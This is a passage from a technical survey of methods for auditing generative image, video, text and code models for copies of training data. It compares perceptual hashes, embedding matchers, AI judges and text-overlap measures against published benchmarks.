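In *SoK*, a survey of content moderation for encrypted services, Scheffler and Mayer (2023) cite false-positive rates for perceptual hashes ranging from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 100 million. They show that if people share 4.5 billion harmless images a day on WhatsApp, the lowest rate would produce about 135 false alarms a day and the highest would produce 4.5 million.

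The US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children has claimed an even lower false-positive rate for PhotoDNA, below 1 in 1 trillion, with fewer than 2% of copies missed. *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* advises treating both numbers carefully because so little detail is available about their origin.

These rates describe different hashes at different thresholds, and they come from sources with different interests. Scheffler and Mayer's figure of 1 in 1,000 is a generous reading of an academic comparison of several hashes, while 3 in 100 million is Apple's claim for NeuralHash. Some hashes are also bad at telling pictures apart. McKeown and Buchanan hashed a million photographs with ColourHash, which relies on the distribution of colours, and found three groups of more than 20,000 photographs in which every photograph had the same hash. With pHash, PDQ and NeuralHash,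 no such group had more than five photographs.

Results also depend on the choice of test images. In McKeown and Buchanan's sample of 50 million random pairs of photographs, no pair had pHash codes closer than 6 bits, but Aubin and colleagues show unrelated images only 1 bit apart. One such group contains a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each small against a plain background, and another contains a shoe and an SD card, each centred on white. Pictures like these have almost no coarse structure apart from a blob in the middle, and they are far more common in a web collection full of product shots than among Flickr photographs. The web collection also offers many more chances for a coincidence, since 100 million images form about 5 × 10^15 pairs.

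Adding the same feature to unrelated pictures can also make them match. When McKeown and Buchanan put one watermark on all their photographs and compared random pairs again, at least one pair now had identical pHash codes. A black border had a larger effect on average, lowering the typical distance between unrelated photographs from 49% of the bits to 43%. Auditors should therefore expect extra false matches among reference pictures that share a frame or stock-photo watermark.

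A published false-match rate can refer to one pair of images or to one image checked against a whole list, and the two kinds of rate can't be compared directly. A hash that wrongly matches one pair in a billion will wrongly flag about one image in 1,000 if the list has a million entries.

### What a looser threshold costs

An auditor can catch more cropped copies by raising the maximum distance for a match, but this also produces more false matches. McKeown and Buchanan's results allow a rough estimate of the trade-off. With PDQ, the distance between unrelated photographs averages 50% of the bits, with a standard deviation of 3.2 percentage points. For copies with 5% cropped from each side, the average is 32.6% and the standard deviation is 5.6 points. If both sets of distances follow a bell curve, the rates of missed copies and false matches change as follows.

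| Maximum distance for a match | Cropped copies found | False matches per output, with a million unrelated reference images |
|---|---|---|
| 31 bits | almost none | almost none |
| 84 bits | 50% | 0.04 |
| 96 bits | 81% | 50 |
| 107 bits | 95% | 5,300 |

At 84 bits, an audit of 10,000 outputs would produce about 400 false matches, which a person could check in a day or two. At 96 bits, it would produce about half a million. The auditor can therefore find about half of these cropped copies with a manageable amount of checking, but finding nearly all of them would produce too many false matches to check.

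The bell curve is an approximation, and it is least reliable at very small distances. It implies that two unrelated photographs would practically never be within 31 bits of each other, but the closest pair in McKeown and Buchanan's sample was 10 bits apart. Those two photographs may have been near-duplicates, because the researchers had removed only identical files. If they were not, false matches at strict thresholds are more common than the curve implies.

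Loosening the threshold does not help detect mirrored copies, because their distances centre on the same value as those of unrelated pictures. The auditor can instead hash a mirrored version of each output as well, which doubles the number of comparisons. PDQ has a built-in option that produces extra hashes for rotated and mirrored versions of an image. Dalins and colleagues also tried this option on cropped images, but the closest hash was still about 57 bits away on average. Detecting crops this way would have required a threshold of nearly 60, which they expected to produce more false positives.

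### Copies that a model draws

All of these tests used copies made from existing files or paper originals. No published study appears to have tested pHash, PDQ or PhotoDNA on copies generated by an image model, so their recall in such an audit is unknown. Researchers who study copying by image models have mostly used other measures. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024), for example, uses SSCD, partly because it tolerates changes such as colour shifts, which helps when a model has memorized only part of an image.

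Other measures also have failings. *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) compared 2,500 images from each of two generators with human artworks, using one embedding and two measures of visual similarity. The comparison flagged seven images, but each showed an entirely different subject from the painting it was matched to. Some shared only warm colours and a painterly texture with a religious scene by Correggio.

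A hash's performance probably depends on the kind of copy. *SolidMark* (2025), a paper on measuring memorization, distinguishes pixel-level copies from reconstructive ones, which repeat a particular object or person in an otherwise different picture.

A perceptual hash should catch most pixel-level copies. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* describes copies extracted from Stable Diffusion, the closest of which differed from their originals by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A medium-quality JPEG differs by about 0.02, and even low-quality JPEG compression changed less than 1% of a hash's bits in McKeown and Buchanan's tests. But *Extracting Training Data* also counted images with differences of up to 0.15 as copies, and it is less clear that a hash would match those.

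A perceptual hash can't reliably detect reconstructive copies. Every DCT coefficient depends on the whole picture, so no part of the hash corresponds to a single object. If an output shows a memorized sofa in a different room, or in a different place in the same room, the hash changes much as it would for a new picture. Loosening the threshold doesn't fix this, because the distance between hashes reflects the room as much as the sofa.

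A template copy, such as a stock photograph of a T-shirt with a new design on it, keeps the coarse layout of the original, so its hash may stay close to the original's. But pHash also tends to confuse pictures of different products centred on a white background, so a match would be weak evidence of copying until someone had looked at both pictures.

Hashes are still attractive for finding near-exact copies because they are small enough to make searching very large reference sets practical. Somepalli and colleagues could search only a small part of Stable Diffusion's two billion training images. The 64-bit hashes of all two billion would take up 16 gigabytes, while SSCD embeddings of 512 numbers each would need about 4 terabytes. Computing the hashes would take one machine 80 days at the 289 images per second that Mendez and colleagues measured, not counting the time to download the images.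 An auditor could then check any output against the entire training set for near-exact copies, but would need another method to look for redrawn ones.

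## Comparing images by embedding

Auditors usually look for redrawn copies by comparing embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network computes from images. SSCD, the network that many studies of copying use, can detect a piece of one picture inside another, which a perceptual hash can't do. But it often gives low scores to copies that an image model has drawn, and a score that indicates copying in one kind of image doesn't always do so in another.

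### What SSCD, CLIP and DINO learn

SSCD learns from copies that its developers make automatically, so nobody has to label the training images. Each round of training has three steps:

1. Take a batch of photographs and make two altered versions of each, using edits such as crops, flips and colour changes.
2. Compute an embedding of every version.
3. Adjust the network so that the two versions of one photograph score higher with each other than with the rest of the batch.

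The third step reduces a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly:

loss = −log [ exp(s/τ) / (exp(s/τ) + Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)) ]

Here s is the cosine similarity between the two versions of a photograph, each sⱼ is the similarity between one version and some other photograph, and τ is a constant. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the batch contains two other photographs, with similarities of 0.3 and 0.1. If the similarity between the two versions is 0.4, the fraction in brackets is 0.71 and the loss is 0.35. If training raises that similarity to 0.8, the loss falls below 0.01. SSCD's training also includes a term that pushes neighbouring embeddings apart, so that unrelated pictures don't bunch together.

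OpenAI's CLIP is trained on images and their captions. It places each image near the text that describes it, so two images that fit the same description end up close together even if they share no pixels. Facebook's DINO is trained without captions to give matching outputs for different crops of one image, but in practice it responds to subject matter more than SSCD does.

Somepalli and colleagues compared ten networks before they audited Stable Diffusion. Each network ranked a collection of images by similarity to a query. The table shows mean average precision, which reaches 100 if all the true matches come at the top of every list.

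| What the query and its true match share | SSCD | DINO | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same Paris landmark, photographed separately | 45.8 | 45.4 | 68.9 |
| The same object in a different setting | 53.5 | 50.1 | 73.2 |
| An object or background cut from one photograph, altered and pasted into another | 67.0 | 46.4 | 20.4 |
| A square patch pasted into another photograph | 89.8 | 93.5 | 59.5 |
| A square patch, with a diffusion model filling in everything around it | 96.1 | 95.9 | 8.8 |

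Of CLIP, SSCD and DINO, CLIP was the best at finding separate photographs of the same thing, which don't count as near-duplicates, and the worst at finding reused pieces of a photograph. SSCD and DINO did much better on the reused pieces. In all three tests of reused pieces, the shared region came from the original file, so the results don't show how well any of the networks recognises an object that a generative model has redrawn.

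Comparing whole images also causes trouble when an output combines pieces of several. Suppose a generated picture contains a car from one photograph and a tree from another. A good matcher should place it very close to both. But distances between embeddings obey the triangle inequality, so if the output lies 0.2 from each photograph, the two photographs can't be more than 0.4 apart, although they have nothing in common. To get around this, Somepalli and colleagues split DINO's embeddings into chunks, compared the corresponding chunks and kept the highest score, so that a match in one chunk was enough. (The DINO column above uses this method.)

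SSCD and the chunked version of DINO often flagged the same Stable Diffusion outputs but returned different matches for them. For one picture of a woman in a dress, SSCD's ten nearest matches were all copies of a single training image with the same outlines as the output, while DINO's matches were more varied.

### One step of an audit

The auditor stores an embedding of every reference image, then computes one for each output and finds the stored embedding most similar to it. Suppose an output has similarity scores of 0.08, 0.71 and 0.33 against three reference images. The second image is the nearest, and with a threshold of 0.5 the auditor would flag the output and look at the two pictures side by side. The search is fast even for large reference sets. Wang and colleagues compared an output with 12 million images in less than a tenth of a second on one graphics processor.

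Somepalli and colleagues established the method for this kind of audit. They used a threshold of 0.5 on SSCD scores and reported that 1.88% of their 9,000 outputs matched a training image. Searching the whole reference set mattered, because every match was with an image other than the one whose caption was used as the prompt.

The researchers chose the threshold by looking at pairs, but their counts of repeated images give it some indirect support. A training image picked at random had an average of 11.6 duplicates in the training data. The nearest match to a typical output had only 3.1, but nearest matches with scores above 0.5 had 34.1. Models tend to memorize the images they see most often, so this is roughly what we would expect if many of the high-scoring pairs were real copies. The counts don't show how many copies scored below 0.5, and the researchers thought it highly likely that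 their method had missed some.

### How well the scores agree with human grades

The D-Rep dataset, in which people graded pairs of real and generated images from 0 to 5, allows a more direct test. Wang and colleagues ran 20 publicly available models on 4,000 of its pairs and compared the models' scores with the human grades.

Their main measure was the Pearson correlation, which is 100% if the scores rise exactly in step with the grades and 0% if the two have no linear relationship. A matcher whose scores were all too low by the same amount would still get 100%, so they added a second measure, relative deviation. It divides the error on each pair by the largest error possible for that pair, then averages the results:

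relative deviation = average of |predicted − human| / max(5 − human, human)

If people scored a pair 3 and the matcher scored it 0, the deviation is 3/3, or 100%, because no prediction could be further from 3. If people scored it 5 and the matcher scored it 2, the deviation is 3/5, or 60%.

| Matcher | Correlation with human grades | Relative deviation (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| SSCD | 29.1% | 62.3% |
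| CLIP | 36.8% | 35.8% |
| ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier | 37.5% | 34.5% |
| DINOv2, a later version of DINO | 39.0% | 32.9% |
| GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images | 47.3% | 38.7% |
| Wang and colleagues' detector | 56.3% | 25.6% |

SSCD agreed with human graders less than an ordinary classifier did. The researchers' own detector agreed with them most, but it had the advantage of training on the other 36,000 pairs in D-Rep, which came from the same image generator and were graded by the same ten people. It estimates a probability for each of the six grades, and its training gives partial credit for neighbouring grades, so predicting a 4 for a pair that people graded 3 counts as nearly right.

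These correlations measure agreement across the whole range of grades, not recall of clear copies. Confusing a 1 with a 2 lowers a matcher's correlation but makes no difference to most audits. In principle, a matcher with a modest correlation could still find every pair graded 5.

A second test by Wang and colleagues comes closer to measuring recall. For each of seven image generators, they confirmed 100 pairs that deserved the top grade, and then averaged each matcher's scores. SSCD's averages ranged from 0.116 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 0.303 for a generator called DeepFloyd IF. This puts a rough ceiling on its recall. If no score is negative, an average of 0.116 means that at most 23 of the 100 pairs can have reached 0.5. Over all seven generators the average is about 0.21, so no more than about 41% of the pairs can have reached the threshold that Somepalli and colleagues used. (Cosine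 similarities can be slightly negative, which would raise these ceilings a little.)

CLIP's averages were much higher, from 0.646 to 0.735, but that doesn't make it a good matcher, because a matcher that gave every pair a score of 1 would do perfectly on this test. The researchers print eight example pairs with their scores. CLIP scored the four total copies between 0.63 and 0.87, and the four pairs with no copying between 0.38 and 0.78. SSCD scored the total copies between 0.04 and 0.16, but gave one of the pairs with no copying 0.23, so no threshold on its scores would separate the copies from the rest in these examples.

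Wang and colleagues attribute the low scores to SSCD's training on edited files, but the definition of a copy probably matters too. Their graders could label an image a total replication even if the model had redrawn the whole scene, whereas SSCD is designed to detect reused parts of a picture. Its recall on pixel-level copies is probably far higher than 41%, so an auditor who cares only about those has less reason to avoid it.

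Their own detector makes the opposite mistake, sometimes flagging pairs that shared only a common element, such as grass or a helmet, or a similar theme or style. The copying rates of 10% to 20% that it produced for six popular generators therefore include some false positives, and the researchers don't estimate how many.

### Deciding whether a pair is a copy

In *CopyJudge*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025) turned the same 4,000 pairs into a yes-or-no test by counting grades 4 and 5 as copies. For each matcher, they chose the threshold with the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are. Their results imply that about 27% of the pairs were copies. Each matcher's approximate precision and recall can be calculated from that share and its accuracy and F1 score.

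| Matcher | Accuracy | F1 score | Precision (derived) | Recall (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging every pair | 27% | 42% | 27% | 100% |
| SSCD | 43.7% | 44.4% | 30% | 84% |
| CopyJudge | 75.7% | 51.0% | 55% | 47% |
| Wang and colleagues' detector | 79.9% | 57.1% | 67% | 50% |

SSCD did only slightly better than flagging everything. At its best threshold, it flagged about three quarters of all pairs, and 70% of those flags were wrong. Even the detector that Wang and colleagues trained on this dataset missed half of the copies. For comparison, a matcher that never flagged anything would have been 73% accurate.

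CopyJudge uses vision-language models, which accept both images and text, as judges. It imitates a test that American courts use to decide whether two works are substantially similar:

1. One model describes the composition, colours, themes and other elements of both images.
2. Another removes whatever copyright doesn't protect, such as generic ideas and common patterns.
3. Three models each score the similarity of what remains, from 0 to 1, and give their reasons.
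4. Each sees the others' scores and reasons and may change its own, for up to five rounds.
5. A final model weighs the results and gives the verdict.

All of the judges were GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In a trial on 200 pairs, GPT-4o on its own had an F1 score of 42.4%. Showing it examples that people had graded raised the score to 48.4%, and the full procedure raised it to 51.7%, so the examples accounted for 6 of the 9.3 points gained.

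CopyJudge had a clearer advantage on two small collections that Liu and colleagues made, one of cartoon characters and one of famous artworks. Each had 60 generated images, half of which the researchers considered infringing. CopyJudge classified 55 of the cartoon images correctly, compared with 37 for Wang and colleagues' detector and 35 for SSCD. On the artworks, CopyJudge classified 56 correctly, Wang and colleagues' detector 49 and SSCD 54. SSCD probably did better on the artworks because a generated version of a famous painting usually keeps its layout, while a cartoon character in a new pose may not match any existing picture. The cartoon test therefore measures character recognition more than near-duplicate detection.

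Vision-language models can also overreport copying. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) tested seven models on 1,000 images of Spider-Man, Batman, Iron Man, Superman and Super Mario, some of which resembled the character but not closely enough for people to call them infringing. Without worked examples, GPT-4o found between 91% and 100% of the infringing images, but its precision was only 37% for Batman and at best 71%, for Super Mario. Worked examples usually helped, but not enough to make the verdicts dependable. For instance, they raised the precision of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 on Spider-Man from 42% to 56%.

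Much stronger models have since replaced all of these, so their error rates are a poor guide to how well a vision-language judge would do now. Cost is also an obstacle. Wang and colleagues estimated that using GPT-4V to compare one output with a million reference images would cost about $7,800 at the prices of the time. In a large audit, such a model could realistically judge only the pairs that a cheaper matcher had picked out. It could remove false positives, but it couldn't recover copies that the first matcher had missed.

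### Copies that people notice and matchers miss

Human inspection can find template copies that automatic matching misses. Yarkoni and colleagues looked at existing lists of duplicates in LAION, the collection of web images on which Stable Diffusion trained. Many pictures made from the same stock photograph were not listed as duplicates of each other, because the design, angle, background or lighting differed. Their automatic comparison also failed to group some of Stable Diffusion's outputs that they could trace to a source by browsing shopping websites. They then ran a user study to check the copies they had identified by eye.

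Inspection was practical because they had only 11,400 outputs and already knew which product each one should show. In a larger audit, checking a random sample of unflagged outputs by eye can help, but only if the person checking has some idea of where the originals are.

### Why a threshold can't be carried over

A high score is weaker evidence of copying when all the images in a collection look alike. Somepalli and colleagues saw this when they tested a model trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, by generating 1,000 images in each of 100 categories. Some outputs were very similar to training photographs, scoring up to about 0.65, but the researchers found no exact copies when they checked by hand. The highest scores came from categories such as theatre curtains, peacocks and bananas. Outputs also tended to score higher in categories whose real photographs were more alike,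 with a correlation of 0.6.

Medical images are an extreme case. Narahari, Rajendran and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading*, trained four models to produce images of five-day-old human embryos and used SSCD to check for copying. Studies of more varied images had suggested a threshold of 0.6, but the researchers raised it to 0.85 because embryo images are so similar to one another. They chose this figure by scoring altered copies of real images and by comparing generated images by eye with their nearest real ones.

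They concluded that the models were producing new images. But they checked only 50 outputs from each model at each of three settings. Even if none of those 50 was a copy, up to about 6% of all outputs at that setting could be. The higher threshold also makes it easier for an imperfect copy to pass as new. It may well be the right choice for embryos, but a finding of "no copying" at 0.85 is hard to compare with one at 0.6.

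Brain scans provide the clearest measurement of the problem. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026) tested several matchers on 8,780 pairs of one real and one generated scan. Three experts had labelled each pair as unrelated, a near-duplicate or an exact duplicate, and agreed almost perfectly. With thresholds that another team had published, SSCD classed nearly every pair as an exact duplicate, although only about 4% were. Its macro F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for the three classes, was 2.9%. Choosing new thresholds for brain scans raised it to 66.2% without changing the embeddings.

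### A matcher built for brain scans

The same study introduces DeepSSIM++, a matcher designed for medical images. It builds on the Structural Similarity Index (SSIM), an older measure that compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two images region by region. SSIM works well on scans that line up exactly, but a small shift or rotation can make the score unreliable. SSIM is also slow because it has to compare the pixels of every pair.

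DeepSSIM++ is a neural network that learns to predict the SSIM score two scans would have if they were aligned. For each training pair, the researchers aligned the scans and computed their SSIM score. They then randomly flipped, rotated, shifted or zoomed the scans, or altered their contrast and added noise. They trained the network to make the cosine similarity of the altered scans' embeddings close to the score for the aligned scans, so it learned to ignore changes in position and appearance while remaining sensitive to anatomy. DeepSSIM++ treats pairs scoring 0.92 or more as exact duplicates and those scoring between 0.76 and 0.92 as near-duplicates.

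To get enough copies for a test, the researchers encouraged an image model to memorize. They trained it for a long time on 2,195 scans, repeated some of them up to 15 times and gave each scan a unique caption. They then tested the matchers first on pairs that lined up and then on pairs they had altered at random. The table gives macro F1 scores, with thresholds chosen for this dataset where the method allowed.

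| Matcher | Aligned pairs | Altered pairs |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM | 93.9% | 29.5% |
| Pixel distance | 81.6% | 31.1% |
| SSCD | 66.2% | 41.8% |
| BioMedCLIP, a version of CLIP for medical images | 29.5% | 36.4% |
| DeepSSIM, the team's earlier matcher | 68.3% | 67.2% |
| DeepSSIM++ | 84.8% | 81.4% |

Scardace and colleagues report an average improvement over the other methods of 33 percentage points on aligned pairs and 46 on altered ones. Some very weak competitors inflate the first average. On aligned scans, DeepSSIM++ scored only about three points higher than pixel distance and did worse than SSIM. Its main advantage is on altered scans, where it scored almost twice as high as SSCD. It was also much faster than SSIM, comparing about 200 million pairs in five seconds, while SSIM took 90 minutes on a graphics processor.

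Even so, it identified only 69% of the exact duplicates on aligned scans and 58% on altered ones. The researchers say it tends to classify borderline cases as near-duplicates, so an auditor who reviewed both categories would miss fewer copies than these figures suggest.

The researchers built both the matcher and the benchmark, which probably favours their method. The test pairs differ from the training pairs, but both come from the same 2,195 real scans and the same image model. DeepSSIM++ was also trained on flips, rotations and contrast changes like those in the second test, whereas SSCD was never trained on brain scans. Scores could be lower on scans from another hospital or copies from another model. Scardace and colleagues expect the similarity measure to work in other domains, but caution that its thresholds may need recalibrating for each new dataset.

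A threshold can fail even when the matcher and the source of the images stay the same. In *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models*, Scardace, Puglisi and colleagues (2025) set thresholds of 0.6 and 0.85 for their earlier matcher, DeepSSIM. The 2026 study used scans from the same two public collections, but the team revised its labels and test pairs. The old thresholds then gave a macro F1 score of only 41.3% on aligned pairs, compared with 68.3% after recalibration.

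### Video

Auditors can extend the method to video by treating each video as a series of images. Chowdhury and Tonmoy (2026), in *Copyright Leakage Detection in AI Generated Videos*, computed an embedding for each frame, averaged the embeddings and compared the result with 250 reference pictures of 50 copyrighted subjects, mostly characters. They used 40% of their videos to choose a threshold of 0.77 and the rest for testing. The matcher flagged 138 of 139 copied videos and none of 112 clean ones.

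These numbers are less impressive than they look, because the two groups of videos differed in more than copying. The researchers made the copied videos by giving a reference picture to one pair of generators, which redrew and then animated it. They made the clean videos with a different generator, from text descriptions of invented subjects. A matcher could therefore separate the groups partly by detecting differences in the generators' visual styles. A fairer test would use the same generator for both groups and include clean videos that resemble the copyrighted characters.

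The test also doesn't cover memorization. Each copied video started from a picture the researchers supplied, so its subject probably stayed closer to the reference than it would in a copy reproduced from training data. Chowdhury and Tonmoy did not test cropped or recoloured videos, or compare their network with SSCD or CLIP. Because their method averages the frames, a copied image that appears in only a few seconds of a long video will also have little effect on the result.

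Finally, 112 clean videos are too few to establish a low false positive rate. With no false alarms in 112, the true rate could still be as high as 2.6%, or about 260 false alarms in an audit of 10,000 clean videos.

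## Comparing text and code

Text is easier to compare than images, because a word either matches or it doesn't. An auditor who has the training data can find every long passage that an output shares with it word for word. Copies with scattered small changes are harder to catch, and even a perfect match doesn't always mean the model memorized the text.

### Four ways to compare two texts

Take an invented sentence and a copy with two words changed:

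- **Original:** The old ferry left the harbour at dawn, carrying forty passengers and a cargo of salt to the northern islands.
- **Copy:** The old ferry left the port at dawn, carrying forty passengers and a load of salt to the northern islands.

The simplest test looks for a run of consecutive words that appears in both texts. To apply this test to a large reference set, the auditor first builds an index, which lets a computer look up any run without reading the whole set. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) presents an index of the same name that can search text on the scale of the internet.

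The auditor also has to choose a minimum length for a match. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI used shared runs of 50 characters to check for overlap between GPT-4's training data and test questions, while Meta used runs of eight tokens for Llama 3. The ferry sentences share at most seven words in a row ("at dawn, carrying forty passengers and a"), so a test that requires eight words finds no match.

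A shorter minimum match length catches more altered copies, but also more stock phrases. One compromise is to tie the minimum to the length of the passage. *Hubble* (2025), which presents a set of models for studying memorization, searched the models' training data for copies of certain test passages. For passages longer than 40 tokens, it looked for shared runs half as long as the passage, and the matches were then checked by hand.

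Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. The ferry sentences are two substitutions apart, or 10% of their 20 words, so an auditor who allows changes to a tenth of the words would declare a match. Edit distance also handles missing words well. If the copy had dropped "old" as well, the distance would rise only to three, whereas a position-by-position comparison would find a mismatch at almost every word after the gap. It handles reordering badly, since moving a paragraph takes about as many edits as deleting and retyping it. It is also too slow to run on every pair of texts in a large collection.

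MinHash is a faster way to find texts that overlap heavily:

1. Break each text into overlapping runs, such as every sequence of seven consecutive characters.
2. Use a hash function to turn each run into an arbitrary number, and keep only the smallest number.
3. Repeat this with, say, 128 different hash functions, so that each text has a signature of 128 numbers.
4. Count how often the two signatures agree.

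The share of agreements estimates the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of runs in both texts divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This works because the smallest number is equally likely to come from any of the runs in the two texts, and the signatures agree only when it comes from a run that both contain. The ferry sentences share 80 of their 124 distinct seven-character runs, a similarity of 0.65. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using runs of this length to keep test questions out of the training data, with a threshold of 0.80, which the ferry sentences don't meet.

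Comparing every pair of signatures would still take too long, so developers use locality-sensitive hashing to narrow the search. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) divides each signature's 128 numbers into 32 bands of four. The computer considers a pair only if all four numbers agree in at least one band, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − J⁴)³² for a pair with similarity J. This method would almost never miss a pair with a similarity of 0.8, but it would miss about 13% of pairs with a similarity of 0.5. Raising the similarity threshold also reduced the number of near-duplicate families found among 40,000 news passages, from 1,726 at 0.5 to 921 at 0.8 and 508 at 0.9.

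MinHash can still find far more than a search for identical texts. In *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), exact comparison flagged 5.81% of 13,197 chatbot prompts as duplicates, and MinHash flagged 31.32%. MinHash's main weakness for auditors is that it compares whole texts. If a model copies a 100-word paragraph into a 1,000-word answer, the similarity between the paragraph and the answer is about 0.1.

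Researchers designed BLEU and ROUGE to score machine translations and summaries. BLEU measures what share of the output's runs of one, two, three and four words also occur in the original, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. For the ferry sentences the shares are 18/20, 15/19, 12/18 and 9/17, which gives a score of 0.71, just below 0.75, a common threshold for near-verbatim copying. ROUGE measures how much of the original appears in the output. One version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that occur in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Here that series contains 18 of the original's 20 words, which gives a score of 0.9.

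None of these comparisons can reliably detect a thorough paraphrase or a translation.

### Verifying that a model has reproduced a book

An audit of a commercial model has to rely on the length of a match, because outsiders can't check whether the text was in the training data. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four such models on thirteen books. They wanted matches so long that memorization was by far the most plausible explanation, but they couldn't insist on exact copies, since the outputs ran to many thousands of words and contained small errors. They used this rule:

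1. Find the longest run of words that the book and the output share, then search the text before and after it in the same way.
2. Join neighbouring runs if at most two unmatched words separate them in either text. Discard anything still shorter than 20 words.
3. Join the remaining passages across gaps of up to ten words, and discard anything shorter than 100 words.

The gaps must also be similar in length in both texts, so that the rule doesn't join unrelated passages. In an example from *Frankenstein*, small differences had broken one passage into six runs. Step 2 joined four of them, and step 3 joined everything into one 141-word passage.

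The final score is the number of matching words in the surviving passages, divided by the length of the book. Ahmed and colleagues chose to miss some copying to avoid false claims. Their score leaves out the unmatched words in the gaps, counts a repeated passage only once and can miss passages that appear in the wrong order. Step 2 could discard an entire copied page if it had a change every dozen words. By comparison, earlier work on ChatGPT accepted exact matches of about 38 words.

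The rule also excludes retellings. Where *A Game of Thrones* has "A shadow emerged from the dark of the wood", GPT-4.1 wrote "A shadow emerged from the trees". It then narrated the same scene with the same characters, but its score for the book was zero.

The table shows how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* each model reproduced, and the length in words of the longest passage it reproduced from each of three books.

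| Model | Share of *Harry Potter* | Longest passage: *Harry Potter* | *The Hobbit* | *A Game of Thrones* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 | 8,835 | 1,091 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 | 571 | 138 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 | 1,816 | 836 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 | 205 | 0 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Most of the other experiments recovered 10% of a book or less, but that can still be thousands of words. The 4.0% of *Harry Potter* recovered from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words, and the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* recovered from Grok 3 is about 3,700.

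These figures can't be used to rank the models by risk, because the researchers used different settings for each and mostly reported the run that recovered the most text. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low score may reflect the refusal more than a lack of memorization. Newer models have since replaced all four.

As a control, Ahmed and colleagues tested the models on a novel published in July 2025, after their training data ended. None of the models passed a preliminary test on its opening lines. That is reassuring, but it means the control never tested the 100-word rule itself. All four models also failed the preliminary test on *The Duchess War*, an older novel in a widely used training collection, so a failure doesn't show that a model never saw the book.

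### How many changes to allow

For short passages, auditors can set a limit on edit distance instead. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues do this in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (March 2026), using the same limit of five token edits in 50 as the study of *The Da Vinci Code*. They also add up the probabilities of different near-verbatim versions, since a model may produce any of them.

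In one example from *The Great Gatsby*, an early Llama model had a 14.3% chance of continuing a passage exactly. Two slightly different versions had chances of 14.8% and 6.7%, so the chance of a near-verbatim copy was at least 35.8%, two and a half times the chance of an exact one. A common shortcut is to check only the output the model gives when it always chooses the most likely next token. In this example, that output was one of the inexact versions, so an auditor who took this shortcut and searched only for exact matches would have found no copy.

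The difference between verbatim and near-verbatim extraction is also large across many passages. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, an open model, on passages from Wikipedia and found that 1.42% were extractable verbatim and 2.57% near-verbatim. They counted a passage as extractable if the model had at least a 0.1% chance of producing it. For some passages, the chance rose from zero for an exact copy to over 85% for a near-verbatim one. These figures are lower bounds, because a 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with two or fewer substitutions, too many to check.

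A limit of five edits can still exclude obvious copies. For example, if a model reproduces a passage of dialogue word for word but replaces six curly quotation marks with straight ones, the output is six edits from the original when each mark is a separate token. Differences in line breaks and formatting symbols can also push a copy over the limit. Auditors can avoid much of this by converting both texts to a standard form before comparing them, and Ahmed and colleagues did some light conversion. The limit can also be too generous, because an edit that changes a date or removes the word "not" counts the same as one that changes a comma.

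### Code

Copied code can share little text with the original. Researchers who study duplicated code distinguish four degrees of similarity: code that is identical apart from spacing and comments, code with renamed variables, code with some altered statements, and code that does the same job in a different way. Text comparison becomes less useful with each degree.

In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) measured both textual and functional copying. They began with near-verbatim copies, which they defined as outputs with a BLEU score of at least 0.75. They tested OLMo 3 32B after it had trained on CraneCode, a collection of rewritten Python code, and compared it with an earlier version of the same model that had not yet trained on that code.

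The trained model completed about 80 of the 5,000 CraneCode functions near-verbatim (1.6%), and the earlier version completed about 60 (1.2%). An auditor who tested only the trained model might have attributed all 80 matches to CraneCode, but training on CraneCode had raised the count by only about 20. Some of the other matches may have been boilerplate that any capable model could predict, and in other cases the earlier version may have memorized nearly identical code from another source. Either way, they are not evidence that the model memorized CraneCode.

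To find functional copies, Meeus and colleagues had an AI coding agent run each original function and the model's version on about ten inputs. The agent compared what the functions returned, along with side effects such as error messages and files written. The researchers counted a function as functionally memorized if it met three conditions:

- The trained model's version behaved like the original on at least 80% of the inputs.
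- Its BLEU score was below 0.75.
- The earlier model's version did not reach 80%.

Across four models and five programming languages, between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions met all three criteria. Text comparison missed more than 90% of the functions that the behaviour test flagged. In one case, the trained model's code had a BLEU score of only 0.26 but reproduced the original's hard-coded rules and matched the original on 80% of inputs, while the earlier model's version matched on none.

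These rates apply only to functions that a language model had selected as containing meaningful logic, not to code in general. Meeus and colleagues describe any leak of such a function as a violation of intellectual property. That seems too strong, because copyright generally protects how a programmer writes code rather than what the code does. The owner of a secret trading algorithm would still have good reason to worry about a leak.

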